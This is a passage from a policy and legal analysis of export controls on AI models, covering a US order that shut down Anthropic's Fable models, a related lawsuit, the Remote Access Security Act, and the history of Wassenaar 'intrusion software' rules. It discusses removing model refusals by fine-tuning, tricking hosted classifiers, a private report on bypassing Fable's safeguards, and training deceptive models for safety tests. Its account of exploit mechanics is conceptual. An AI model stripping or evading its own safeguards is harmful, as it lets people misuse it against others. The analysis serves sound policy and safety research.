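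Sanctions law reaches services more easily than export controls do. The Treasury already forbids Americans to provide certain cloud services to Russia, so it could presumably bar a fine-tuning service for a named Russian buyer without deciding whether anything had been exported. But the main statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The EAR also restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes and some military intelligence agencies, even when no item crosses a border. An American provider that knowingly fine-tuned a model for Russian military intelligence would already face liability under that rule. Existing law is therefore better suited to restricting a known, dangerous customer than an anonymous one or a risky kind of customization.

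### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June over the order that had led Anthropic to disable the models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). Legion had used Fable to build and run its platform and said it had a contractual right to do so. It asked the court to set the order aside, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and that Fable and its answers were protected informational materials.

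Legion was well placed to raise the question of remote access because, as far as the case shows, it had received no weights, it had no connection with military intelligence, and its foreign staff lived in a close American ally. The 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary court review, so challengers generally have to argue, as Legion did, that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

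The court never ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The order had lasted 18 days and the case a week. American courts sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and too brief to litigate, but somebody has to keep the case going, and a business that has just got its software back has little reason to pay for that.

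### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that would settle the question for future cases. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its supporters talked mostly about Chinese companies that rent American chips they aren't allowed to buy, but its text covers much more than that.

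The House bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use, over a network, of any item subject to American export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill's definition is not limited to people from particular countries, although one of the cosponsors told the House that the bill applied to people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The definition would cover a Canadian in Toronto, and apparently also a Canadian in San Francisco who uses a model on a server in Virginia, because its only geographic condition is that the user and the item are in different places.

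This would remove most of the doubt about hosted models. BIS could write a rule for foreign customers who fine-tune a model through its provider, or for those who use a version with its safeguards switched off. The bill wouldn't impose either rule, and it doesn't mention safeguards, so BIS would still have to define which changes need a licence.

The Senate version, which Senator McCormick's office announced in December (*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025), is much narrower. According to IAPS, it covers only items on the Commerce Control List, only customers connected with the four countries, Hong Kong or Macau, and only rented computing infrastructure. It would cover someone who rents bare machines and brings their own software, but it might not cover someone who uses a managed training service, and it would not cover someone who uses a finished application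 such as Fable.

IAPS recommends extending the Senate bill to managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The wording includes fine-tuning, but the controlled item would still be the chip. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to tune a model for customer service on controlled American chips, even if it removed none of the model's refusals, while the Toronto company could remove all of them without a licence.

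Opponents of the order have cited the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed, since Congress would have little reason to grant BIS authority it already had. In the House debate, Representative Lawler, the bill's sponsor, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". His statement helps show how people understood the law in January, but courts usually give little weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier statute, especially when the later bill has not passed. Another supporter said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access, which leaves the government some room to argue that it does so implicitly.

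The bill had not become law by late June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging its passage. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*, an unofficial tracker, listed the House version as waiting in the Senate Banking Committee, and there is no sign of a Senate vote since. Commerce issued a regulation in November on China's remote access to advanced computing, which Kurland discusses in *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026), but that rule covers computing power rather than the use of models.

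### The power as a threat

No other order of this kind against an AI developer is publicly known. There could be others, though, because BIS normally keeps is-informed letters private, unlike ordinary regulations. The June letter became public because it shut down a widely used product.

Officials have continued to cite this power. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward under a voluntary scheme, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He also told the committee that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the process in which the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. *Emil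 Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a government request can be enough to limit a model's release. On 26 June, while the order on Fable was still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners approved by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal, but OpenAI followed it, and there is no report that it had received an export order.

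A provider that wants to sell fine-tuning abroad is in a similar position. The cloud opinions suggest that it needs no licence, no court has ruled otherwise, and no published rule specifies how well the tuned model must resist misuse. But BIS can impose a licence requirement in an afternoon, so the provider may ask officials for permission that the law does not clearly require.

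## How the Wassenaar Arrangement defined intrusion software

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 because researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but it never wrote down what kind of bypass would justify a licence requirement. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement faced a similar drafting problem in 2013, when they tried to describe software for breaking into computers and phones. They defined it largely by the protections it gets past.

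### The sales behind the 2013 entries

In 2011, the Wall Street Journal estimated that the market for surveillance tools was worth about $5 billion a year, up from almost nothing in 2001. According to Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner (2014), documents from regimes that fell in that year's Arab uprisings drew attention to the trade, and it emerged that companies had exported surveillance technology to Gaddafi's Libya and Assad's Syria. Companies in the United States, France and Britain then faced legal challenges.

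France was concerned about systems that monitor whole networks. A member of the French parliament complained that Gaddafi's government had used such software to find opponents, many of whom it then imprisoned and tortured. According to Assemblée nationale records, the French government replied that the Arab Spring had shown how this equipment was being used, and that France had made a proposal at Wassenaar in response. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* says the aim was to control systems such as Eagle, which the French company Amesys had supplied to Libya.

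Britain's proposal dealt with spyware that an agency installs on a particular person's device. The best-known example was FinFisher, which the Gamma Group sold to police forces and intelligence agencies. Anderson notes in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies* that Britain had already restricted one such product because it used encryption. That was a weak basis for a control, since the encryption had little to do with the harm. Britain then proposed to list "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)", as quoted in Privacy International's *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*. The final text used the term "intrusion software", which echoed FinFisher's own advertising.

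The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) records both sets of entries as new on 4 December 2013. The French one, 5.A.1.j, caused little trouble because a product must do all of the following to be covered: analyse traffic on a network as large as a national backbone, extract and index the contents, search them by personal details such as a name or phone number, and map the connections between people. The US government expected the entry to cover only five or six products.

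The British entries relied on conditions joined by "or", and almost all the later argument was about them.

### The definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) gives the definition in full. A program is intrusion software if it meets both of these conditions:

1. Somebody specially designed or modified it (A) to avoid detection by monitoring tools or (B) to defeat protective countermeasures.
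2. It (C) extracts or modifies data on a device, or (D) changes the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The test is therefore (A or B) and (C or D).

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. The definition gives three examples of protective countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running instructions stored in memory reserved for data. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where they are. A sandbox confines a program, such as a web browser, to a small part of the system.

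Suppose an attacker sends someone a document whose title is too long for the memory a word processor has set aside for it. The excess text overwrites a stored address that the word processor uses to find its next instruction. The word processor then jumps to an address the attacker chose and follows the attacker's instructions, which satisfies part (D) of the definition. On a modern computer, the attacker usually has to find out first where ASLR has placed code and data in memory, which satisfies part (B). A program that carries out both steps is an exploit, and it meets the definition whether the person running it is a secret policeman or an engineer testing her own company's word processor.

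The definition does not depend on whether the owner of the device agreed. It excludes debuggers, tools for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), software that enforces copyright, and software that manufacturers, administrators or users install to track or recover a device. Only the last exclusion depends on who installs the software.

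The definition also misses some attacks. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) points out that many flaws can be exploited without running any outside instructions. For example, a badly built shop website might show another customer's invoice to anyone who changes a number in the web address. A program that collects every invoice this way extracts data, but it does not count as intrusion software if it has no countermeasure to defeat and is not designed to avoid detection.

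### Controlling the console and leaving out the spyware

The Wassenaar control list included equipment (entry 4.A.5) and software (4.D.4) specially designed or modified to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. Other entries covered the technology behind those products and the tools for developing them.

Anderson worked through FinFisher's catalogues and manuals to find out what this meant for an actual product range:

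| Product | What it does | Position under the 2013 entries |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy | Hides on the target's computer or phone and collects data | Intrusion software, so not itself controlled |
| FinSpy Agent | Lists the targets, displays what FinSpy has collected and configures new copies | Controlled under 4.D.4 |
| FinSpy Master | Gathers the data from infected devices | Controlled under 4.D.4, or 4.A.5 if supplied as hardware |
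| FinFly Web | Creates fake websites that trick people into installing FinSpy | Controlled under 4.D.4 |
| FinFly ISP | Sits inside an internet provider and inserts FinSpy into files as people download them | Controlled under 4.A.5 |

The control covers everything in the range except the spyware. Officials who had worked on the text told Privacy International that the spyware was left out because a control on malware would discourage researchers and antivirus companies from sharing samples, as the group reported in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. Under such a control, a journalist who found FinSpy on her phone might have needed a licence to email a copy to a foreign laboratory. Leaving FinSpy out barely weakened the control, because a police force can do very little with it without the console and servers.

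This structure assumes that a program can be distinguished from the tools that make and deliver it, which Just Security doubted. A security tester might use a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) and a second program to install it. If the controlled item is the line of code that starts the installation, anyone can write a replacement in a minute.

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) raised a related objection in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security …*. Programmers make progress by automating work they once did by hand. Under the 2013 entries, an exploit written by hand is uncontrolled, but a program that generates the same exploit may need a licence. Defenders want such generators because they show which of a product's many bugs an attacker could use, and so which to fix first.

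### "Specially designed" and "technology"

The 2015 edition of the Wassenaar list has 25 pages of definitions but doesn't define "specially designed", so each state had to decide for itself what the phrase meant. Anderson treats it as a defined term for items with properties "peculiarly responsible" for what an entry describes. American regulations do define it in much this way, but the Wassenaar list uses those words in its definition of a different term, "required".

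The phrase "specially designed" excludes general-purpose products on any reading. An ordinary web server can deliver spyware, but it was not designed to. The phrase is less likely to exclude specialised defensive tools. If a company writes a program to deliver exploits to its customers' networks and see which ones work, the company has specially designed that program to deliver intrusion software, even though its motives are good.

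Entry 4.E.1.c, which covers knowledge, applies to "technology" for the "development" of intrusion software, and both terms have broad definitions. Technology is specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product, and it can take the form of documents, training, consulting or "working knowledge". Development means every stage before serial production, including design research and prototype testing.

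Taken together, the definitions mean that the entry covers specific information someone needs to design a program that gets past a computer's protections. A detailed account of an unrepaired flaw and how to use it to take over the machine fits that description well. The entry therefore controls the knowledge needed to write exploits, even though the drafters left exploits themselves off the list.

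For most dual-use technology, the list controls only what is "required", meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance or function. Entry 4.E.1.c omitted that word. Including it might not have narrowed the entry much, because the flaw an exploit uses is what gets it past the protection, so information about the flaw could still count as "required".

Anderson wanted governments to use the technology entry mainly against consultants who help set up spyware. In 2010, Gamma and Dreamlab negotiated to install FinFly ISP for a customer in Oman. The contract included 45 billable days of network analysis, project management, installation and training. Working out how to fit the system into the customer's network is a form of design, so it could count as development. As with the Californian consultancy and its foreign client in the earlier example, the valuable export is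 expert help.

### The wording applied to five cases

The simplest case is a commercial spyware console such as FinSpy Agent, which the drafters meant to control and 4.D.4 plainly covers. 4.D.4 does not cover cheap spyware that anyone can buy, because the list exempts software sold at retail without restriction if the buyer can install it with little help from the supplier. BlackShades cost $40, and Anderson notes that attackers linked to governments used it against dissidents too.

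A **penetration-testing framework** is a kit for attacking a network, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A framework such as Metasploit generates exploits, delivers them and communicates with the programs they install. These are the functions that 4.D.4 describes, although the drafters said that they did not want to control research tools. The free version of Metasploit is exempt because it is open source and therefore in the public domain, but a commercial framework may not be. Some suppliers sell only to security professionals, to reduce misuse, and give those customers a lot of support. Both practices could disqualify them from the retail exemption, so they might need a licence that a less careful seller would not.

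The drafters excluded debuggers by name. These are tools that let a programmer pause a running program, look inside it and change what it does next. Bratus and colleagues object that the exclusion covers finished products, while much of the progress in this field happens in components. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, rewrites parts of other programs in memory. Programmers use it to build debuggers and apply security fixes, and malware authors use it too. A court might not accept that such a component is a debugger on its own.

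Still, Bratus and colleagues sometimes overstate how much the definition covers. They cite browser add-ons as software that changes a program's execution path. An ordinary add-on does this through an interface the browser's developers provide, so it does not avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a countermeasure, and therefore does not meet the first half of the definition.

By the same reasoning, the list doesn't cover an ordinary automatic updater, which downloads a new version of a program and installs it with the system's permission. Nobody intended to control such updaters. Hot-patching is a harder case. The updater repairs a program while it is running, because the program operates something that can't be switched off. To do this, it has to search the memory for the code that ASLR has moved. Bratus and colleagues argue that this defeats ASLR. If they are right, the patch could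 count as intrusion software and the updater as a system for delivering it. An official could answer that an administrator who gives the updater access to the memory hasn't defeated anything, but the list does not define "defeat".

Finally, suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a Norwegian company's browser and sends the company a bug report. She describes the flaw, explains how to use it to take control of a computer, and attaches a short program that demonstrates the attack. The program is probably intrusion software, and no entry controls intrusion software itself. But her explanation may be controlled as technology for developing intrusion software.

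Privacy International spoke to the drafters and concluded that the controls did not cover reports of security flaws, because a controlled item must be specially designed for intrusion and a report is only potentially useful for it. That reasoning works for software and equipment, but the technology entry does not require special design. Whether the entry covers a researcher who reports a flaw to a browser's maker depends on how its word "for" is read. She is outside the entry if "for" refers to her purpose, which is to get the browser fixed, but probably inside it if "for" refers to what the information can be used for.

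The general exemptions may not cover her. Information is in the public domain only if it is available without restrictions on sharing it further, and she has sent hers privately so that the company can fix the flaw first. Basic scientific research is exempt only if its main aim isn't practical. She could avoid any doubt by publishing everything immediately, but then criminals would learn about the flaw at the same time as the company.

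### The American draft of 2015

Because Wassenaar's lists have no legal force, the United States had to write its own version. On 20 May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), and opened it for comment for two months. BIS copied the definition of intrusion software almost word for word and added "required" to the technology entry. But its explanation of the entries contradicted what the drafters had been telling people.

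BIS wrote that the entries for systems and software included penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find vulnerabilities, which was a fair reading of 4.D.4. It also wrote that technology for developing intrusion software included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". That went further than the text, because a company can study a vulnerability to repair it without developing anything that gets past a protection.

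The licensing terms widened the control in practice:

- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada.
- The usual exceptions would not apply, apart from some for the US government's own needs. BIS also removed the exception for mass-market software, which Wassenaar's own list would have allowed.
- Officials would presume that they should refuse a licence for any item that had or supported rootkit or zero-day capabilities. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)
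- Applicants would have to describe their product's functions in detail and hand over the relevant source code if BIS asked for it.

The presumption of refusal could have applied to many ordinary testing frameworks, because a framework that lets users add their own exploits supports zero-day exploits even if its maker supplies none. The draft provided for favourable treatment of some buyers, including most foreign subsidiaries of American companies and government users in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, but a company would still have had to apply for a licence. It might also have needed a licence to discuss an unpublished exploit with a foreign engineer in its own office, since the rules on deemed exports covered the new technology entry.

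The draft kept the exclusion for published material, so open-source tools and public research would have stayed outside the EAR. BIS expected to issue broad licences, and reasoned that it already controlled most of these products for their encryption. But it admitted it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether the rule would harm legitimate research. BIS withdrew the draft after strong objections from the security industry.

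### How far the text matched the drafters' intentions

Negotiators told Just Security that they wanted to restrict large commercial surveillance systems such as FinFisher, not the exploits and rootkits that researchers use. There is little reason to doubt them. Privacy International points out that Britain was then spending £860 million over five years on cyber security and wanted to become a leading exporter of it, so the government is unlikely to have meant to burden its own industry.

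The text partly supports them. It does not control exploits themselves, and it exempts open-source and retail tools and complete debuggers, but it does not exempt commercial testing frameworks or privately shared details of a flaw. The best evidence for this is the American draft, because the United States had agreed to the 2013 text and its export control agency still read the entries as covering both the frameworks and the flaw details.

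Privacy International pointed to some safeguards outside the text. A British exporter could ask officials whether a product was controlled, and they would consider what its maker had designed it for. Prosecutors could also decline to bring a case. These safeguards protect a company with lawyers, but a researcher working alone may decide not to send the email. Even if one government gives an assurance, other members may read the same words differently. The security consultant James Gannon reported that the French exploit seller VUPEN had concluded that the entries covered its products and research.

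Anderson suggested that officials should look beyond an item's technical features to its advertising, customers and use. This would separate FinFisher from Metasploit quite easily, since FinFisher's makers advertised that they sold only to governments. But it would also turn much of the list-based control into an end-use control. The drafters had a particular kind of business in mind, but their definition described programming techniques that other businesses also use.

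### A definition based on taking data

Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software". They argued that spying on someone requires getting data out of that person's device, whereas defenders also have to practise breaking in.

Their definition of exfiltration software has two parts. It is software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the data's creator, or a user or administrator of the computer, has given informed permission. Permission counts as informed only if the person gave it explicitly, through an interface that made clear what the software would take and who would receive it. This part also exempts data that the system passes on as a routine part of its design. Exfiltration software is also software designed to send data out of a network when it runs without the direction of that network's users or administrators.

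This gives better results in most of the five cases. FinSpy is covered because it secretly sends a target's messages to the police. A debugger, an updater and a bug report are normally not covered, because none of them takes data without permission. A penetration test has the permission of the network's administrator.

The proposal also has problems. It would control the spyware itself, so researchers might again need a licence to share samples privately, which the drafters had tried to avoid. It would not cover a program that breaks in and destroys data without sending any out. A jealous husband who administers the family computer could give permission on his wife's behalf. Read strictly, the definition could also restrict the export of a weather app that secretly sells its users' locations. Bratus and colleagues say that phone apps are in no danger because they ask before using sensitive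 data, but many apps don't name everyone who will receive it.

Even so, the proposal recognized that the 2013 text left out consent. FinSpy is objectionable because the phone's owner never agreed to it.

### Exploits and safeguard removal

A tool that removes a model's safeguards is much like an exploit. Both are defined by defeating a protection, and testers use them in the same way attackers do.

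A government could copy the 2013 structure for AI by requiring a licence for tools specially designed to produce altered models, while leaving the altered models themselves uncontrolled so that researchers could exchange and study them. But this rule would miss most safeguard removal, because people usually do it with ordinary fine-tuning software.

Copying the technology entry would have much more effect. It would cover the Californian consultancy, since technical assistance includes consulting. It would also cover people who report weaknesses. Amazon's report on how to get past Fable's safeguards, for example, was private, specific and useful to an attacker. Under a rule like 4.E.1.c, Anthropic might have needed a licence before its own foreign engineers could read the report and fix the problem.

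The 2013 wording may already cover fine-tuning a model specifically to write working exploits. A company that does this has arguably modified software for the "generation" of intrusion software, which 4.D.4 describes. A general-purpose model that can write exploits among many other things would not qualify. It is also uncertain whether weights are software, since the list defines software as a collection of programs and the United States classed weights as technology in 2025. Even if they are, this reading depends on what the company trained the model to do, so a model that no longer refuses any request but has no special training in hacking would probably fall outside the entry.

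The comparison fails in one important respect, because FinSpy breaks into somebody else's phone, while a person who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals on their own computer doesn't break into anyone's system. A test based on the owner's permission, like the one Bratus and colleagues proposed, would therefore not cover this kind of retraining.

A closer comparison is jailbreaking a phone, which means bypassing the manufacturer's restrictions to install other software. The owner defeats a sandbox, but on their own device. Privacy International understood from the drafters that jailbreaking tools would not be controlled, and few people would object to that, because a jailbroken phone is seldom a danger to anyone else. A model without refusals could endanger others if it gives real help to someone who wants to attack a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. The victims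 would have had no part in altering the model and would not have been asked for permission.

A user who tricks Anthropic's classifiers on a hosted model is defeating a protection on somebody else's system, which is fairly close to intrusion. But when Anthropic switches the classifiers off for an approved customer, as it does with Mythos, the system's owner has agreed to the change. A control modelled on intrusion software would therefore fit the user's trick better than the sale to an approved customer, although the sale is the transaction that an export licence could stop.

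## Security researchers' objections and the exemptions that followed

BIS received almost 300 comments on its 2015 draft, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2021). Many commenters argued that the entries were broader than the drafters intended and described the products badly. They also complained that ordinary security work would need too many licences, and that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research.

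Some critics had a financial interest because they sold products the draft covered. Symantec, FireEye and four other security companies formed the Coalition for Responsible Cybersecurity that July, the journalist Hoffman reported. But opponents of the spyware trade also objected. Anderson, who had worked through FinFisher's catalogues, signed joint *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015) with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups. According to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*, some commenters praised the rule's aim and asked for exceptions and clearer definitions.

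### The harm that commenters predicted

The most common worry was about bug reports. Google had paid more than $4 million to researchers from over 30 countries for finding flaws. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for the company, estimated that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences under the draft. They thought the control could reach emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations in person. BIS had published guidance that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled, but Google thought it sometimes would be. The company wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the product's maker.

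The rules on deemed exports made this worse. In a letter quoted by SecurityWeek, four members of Congress pointed out that researchers often send reports to a software company's anonymous mailbox. A researcher in Boston can't know whether the person who opens the message in California is American or Canadian, and if that person is Canadian, the law might treat the message as an export to Canada.

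Companies also expected licensing to hinder their own security work. Harley Geiger of the security company Rapid7 warned that a multinational might need a licence to move a testing tool from one subsidiary to another. Other commenters said that a company that had just been attacked might have to apply for a licence before sending an infected machine to a foreign specialist for examination (Lichtenbaum, Addis and Hindin, 2019, *Cyber-Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States*).

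A security researcher in Switzerland argued on the blog addxorrol that a vague export rule lets officials pressure researchers for their exploits, even if they never prosecute anyone. In the post's example, set in an invented country, an intelligence service wants the exploits of a researcher who would rather report the flaws. If the researcher has ever carried an exploit across a border without a licence, the service can threaten prosecution, or offer quick permission for future exports in return for three months' use of each new exploit. The worry had some basis, because the 2013 Wassenaar entries covered the knowledge needed to develop exploits, and the American draft would have let BIS demand source code from applicants. But the post overstates what Wassenaar had done, since the entries left exploits themselves off the list, and it gives no real case of such pressure.

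### The harm on record

The American draft never took effect, so the recorded cases come from countries that already had rules in force.

Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into phones and browsers for prizes. The company bought each flaw on the spot and immediately passed the details to the product's maker. It withdrew from the November 2015 contest in Japan. HP manager Jewel Timpe told Threatpost that there was no clear way to get licences as fast as the contest required. In *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (2015), the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, called the withdrawal the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

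The loss was real but limited. Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and looked for other sponsors. HP expected to take part in Vancouver the following spring, because Ruiu and Timpe both found Canada's version of the controls much clearer than Japan's. Reports put HP's legal bill at more than $1 million, which Ruiu defended and Timpe would not confirm. The Zero Day Initiative, by then part of Trend Micro, announced a Tokyo contest in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* (2017), months before Wassenaar agreed any exemption for research. The trouble in 2015 therefore seems to have come largely from how Japan applied the Wassenaar text.

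In 2015, Grant Wilcox, a student at Northumbria University in England, removed several pages from his dissertation that described ways around EMET, a free Microsoft tool that protects programs against exploits. His university's ethics board had forbidden him to publish the exploits openly, and he risked losing his degree. Wilcox cited Britain's export rules, and Threatpost presented him as one of the few known casualties of Wassenaar, but open publication would not have broken the export rules. They did discourage him from consulting foreign experts on EMET privately, and when he asked the British tax and customs authority for advice, it referred him to another department.

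The exploit seller VUPEN announced in late 2014 that it was closing its operations in France and moving to Singapore, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. Campaigners against spyware might see this as evidence that the controls had some effect, or that a seller can escape them by moving, but it is hard to count the move as harm to defenders.

None of these cases shows a flaw that stayed unrepaired because a researcher couldn't get a licence. Such harm would be hard to document, though, because a researcher who decides not to report a flaw leaves no record of the decision. Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* (2015) reported that the organisers of the spring 2015 contest in Vancouver told entrants to ask their lawyers about export permission, but nobody knows how many people stayed away as a result.

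### Changing the text

BIS first tried to answer its critics by publishing 32 questions and answers, which drew more criticism. At a House hearing in January 2016, State Department official Ann Ganzer conceded that with what she now knew, "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). On 29 February, Representative Jim Langevin told the House that the Obama administration had decided to renegotiate.

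Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker confirmed this in a letter the next day. Lichtenbaum and colleagues describe the letter as a promise to seek the removal of all the intrusion software controls. But the passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes proposes only to eliminate the control on technology for developing intrusion software and to keep discussing the rest.

Every Wassenaar member has to agree to a change, and in December 2016 they accepted only minor ones. The American delegation, which included technical experts from the security industry, tried again the following year. This time the members agreed on three substantial changes, which Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, sets out:

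- **Tools.** The list had covered software specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software. It now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower term for directing programs that an intruder has installed.
- **Knowledge.** The controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.
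- **Updates.** The list no longer covers software that only delivers updates authorised by the owner or operator of the system.

A researcher in Boston who reports a browser flaw to the browser's Norwegian maker is now clearly outside the control, however one reads the word "for" in the technology entry. An updater that repairs a program while it runs is probably outside it too. The changes helped commercial testing frameworks much less, because one of their main functions is to direct the programs they have installed. The members also did not change the definition of intrusion software.

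BIS still left out the entries on intrusion software and network surveillance when it brought most of the 2017 Wassenaar list into American law in October 2018. It adopted them in October 2021, and they took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar members first agreed on them.

### How the American licence exception works

The 2021 rule put the Wassenaar entries on the Commerce Control List and created a standing exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters ship most of the listed items without a licence. They don't have to notify BIS or file anything, but they do have to work out whether the exception applies. Someone who wants to send a penetration-testing tool abroad has to check five things, according to the final text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* and BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022):

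1. **Do the new entries cover the item at all?** They don't cover published software, exploits themselves, or knowledge that people exchange to get a flaw fixed. Many commercial testing tools also use encryption, and stay under older encryption entries that have their own exceptions.
2. **Is the destination under embargo?** The exception is not available for countries such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba.
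3. **Is the recipient part of a government?** The exception excludes government users from a long list of countries that includes China, Israel and Taiwan. "Government" here extends to state research institutes, to anyone acting on a government's behalf, and to utilities and airports in which the state holds at least 25% of the voting shares. Police and national incident response teams in Israel, Taiwan and Cyprus can still receive some items when they are dealing with an attack.
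4. **Is the recipient a private party in China or another country under the strictest controls?** If so, the exception applies only to certain recipients and purposes. A bank, an insurer, a hospital or an American company's subsidiary can usually receive the tool. So can a private company that needs it to repair a flaw or respond to an incident.
5. **Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without permission?** The permission has to come from the system's owner, operator or administrator. Without it, the exception is unavailable for every destination.

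The fifth check concerns consent, which Bratus and colleagues had criticised the 2013 definition for omitting. An American seller can supply the tool without a licence to a German bank that wants to test its own network. The seller would apparently have to apply for a licence if a German police force wanted the tool to get into a suspect's phone, because the suspect hasn't consented.

Under this exception, an American company may share controlled tools and knowledge with a Chinese engineer in its own office, which counts as a "deemed export", as long as the engineer isn't acting for a government. The exception doesn't cover sharing them with an Iranian national.

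BIS treats knowledge and tools differently. An American researcher can explain a flaw to the engineers of a Chinese state railway so that they can fix it, because the list no longer controls knowledge shared for that purpose. She would need a licence to send them a controlled testing tool for the same repair.

In one of BIS's own examples, a security specialist agrees to train a partner company's defenders in a country such as China, which the exception allows. The partner then invites a few government officials and their technical consultants. If the specialist is going to share controlled material with everyone in the room, the training needs a licence.

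### What critics still found wrong

Only 12 people and organizations commented on the 2021 rule. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that the exception depends so much on the facts of each transaction that it is useful for only a narrow subset of exports. Other critics found its double negatives confusing, and BIS rewrote them in the final version.

One company warned BIS that it would have to check whether foreign bug hunters had government ties before talking to them, and that this would discourage cooperation across borders. In its Federal Register reply (2022), BIS agreed that some exporters would have to check, but it kept the requirement because dropping it would let the governments it was worried about obtain the tools through intermediaries.

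Other commenters wanted broader definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response, because researchers often share what they know without having a particular flaw to fix. BIS replied that the entries had never controlled most of this sharing, such as descriptions of attackers' methods or warnings that a product has a flaw. That reply is fair, but it doesn't help two researchers in different countries who privately work out a new way around a computer's protections. They can't use the exemption for disclosure, since neither is responsible for repairing anything, though they can use the licence exception if both are private citizens of friendly countries.

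BIS also added the consent condition to the encryption exception, because an exporter could otherwise have avoided the condition by adding encryption to a tool and shipping it under that exception.

There is little evidence on how the rule has worked. Before it took effect, BIS forecast 170 additional licence applications a year nationwide, far below the thousands that Google had predicted for itself under the 2015 draft. For the new entries on intrusion software, BIS expected exporters to use the exception for about 1,010 shipments a year and to need a licence for about 50. If the forecast is right, the exception covers about 95% of these shipments, which is hard to reconcile with DLA Piper's description of it. But BIS had no trade records for items it had never listed, so it applied small estimated percentages to all American exports of telecommunications and computing services.

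BIS's estimate of the cost is less convincing. It assumed that 170 applications would each take about half an hour to fill in, at $30 an hour, for a national total of $2,520 a year. This leaves out the time a lawyer spends deciding whether the company needs to apply. One commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but nobody gave BIS a better one.

The exception in force in August 2026 had the same text as in May 2022. The unchanged text and the fall from almost 300 comments to 12 suggest that the security industry finds the rule tolerable, but the same could happen if many small exporters had never heard of it. Neither fact shows whether the rule has stopped anyone from obtaining a surveillance tool.

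### Safety work that needs weakened models

A control on safeguard removal would affect AI researchers more directly than the 2013 entries affected security researchers, because many AI safety experiments consist of removing safeguards. Hossain and colleagues' attacks on open-weight models, OpenAI's malicious version of gpt-oss, and the British and American institutes' tests of closed models all depended on removing them. Other researchers deliberately train small models to deceive, to test whether their methods detect the deception.

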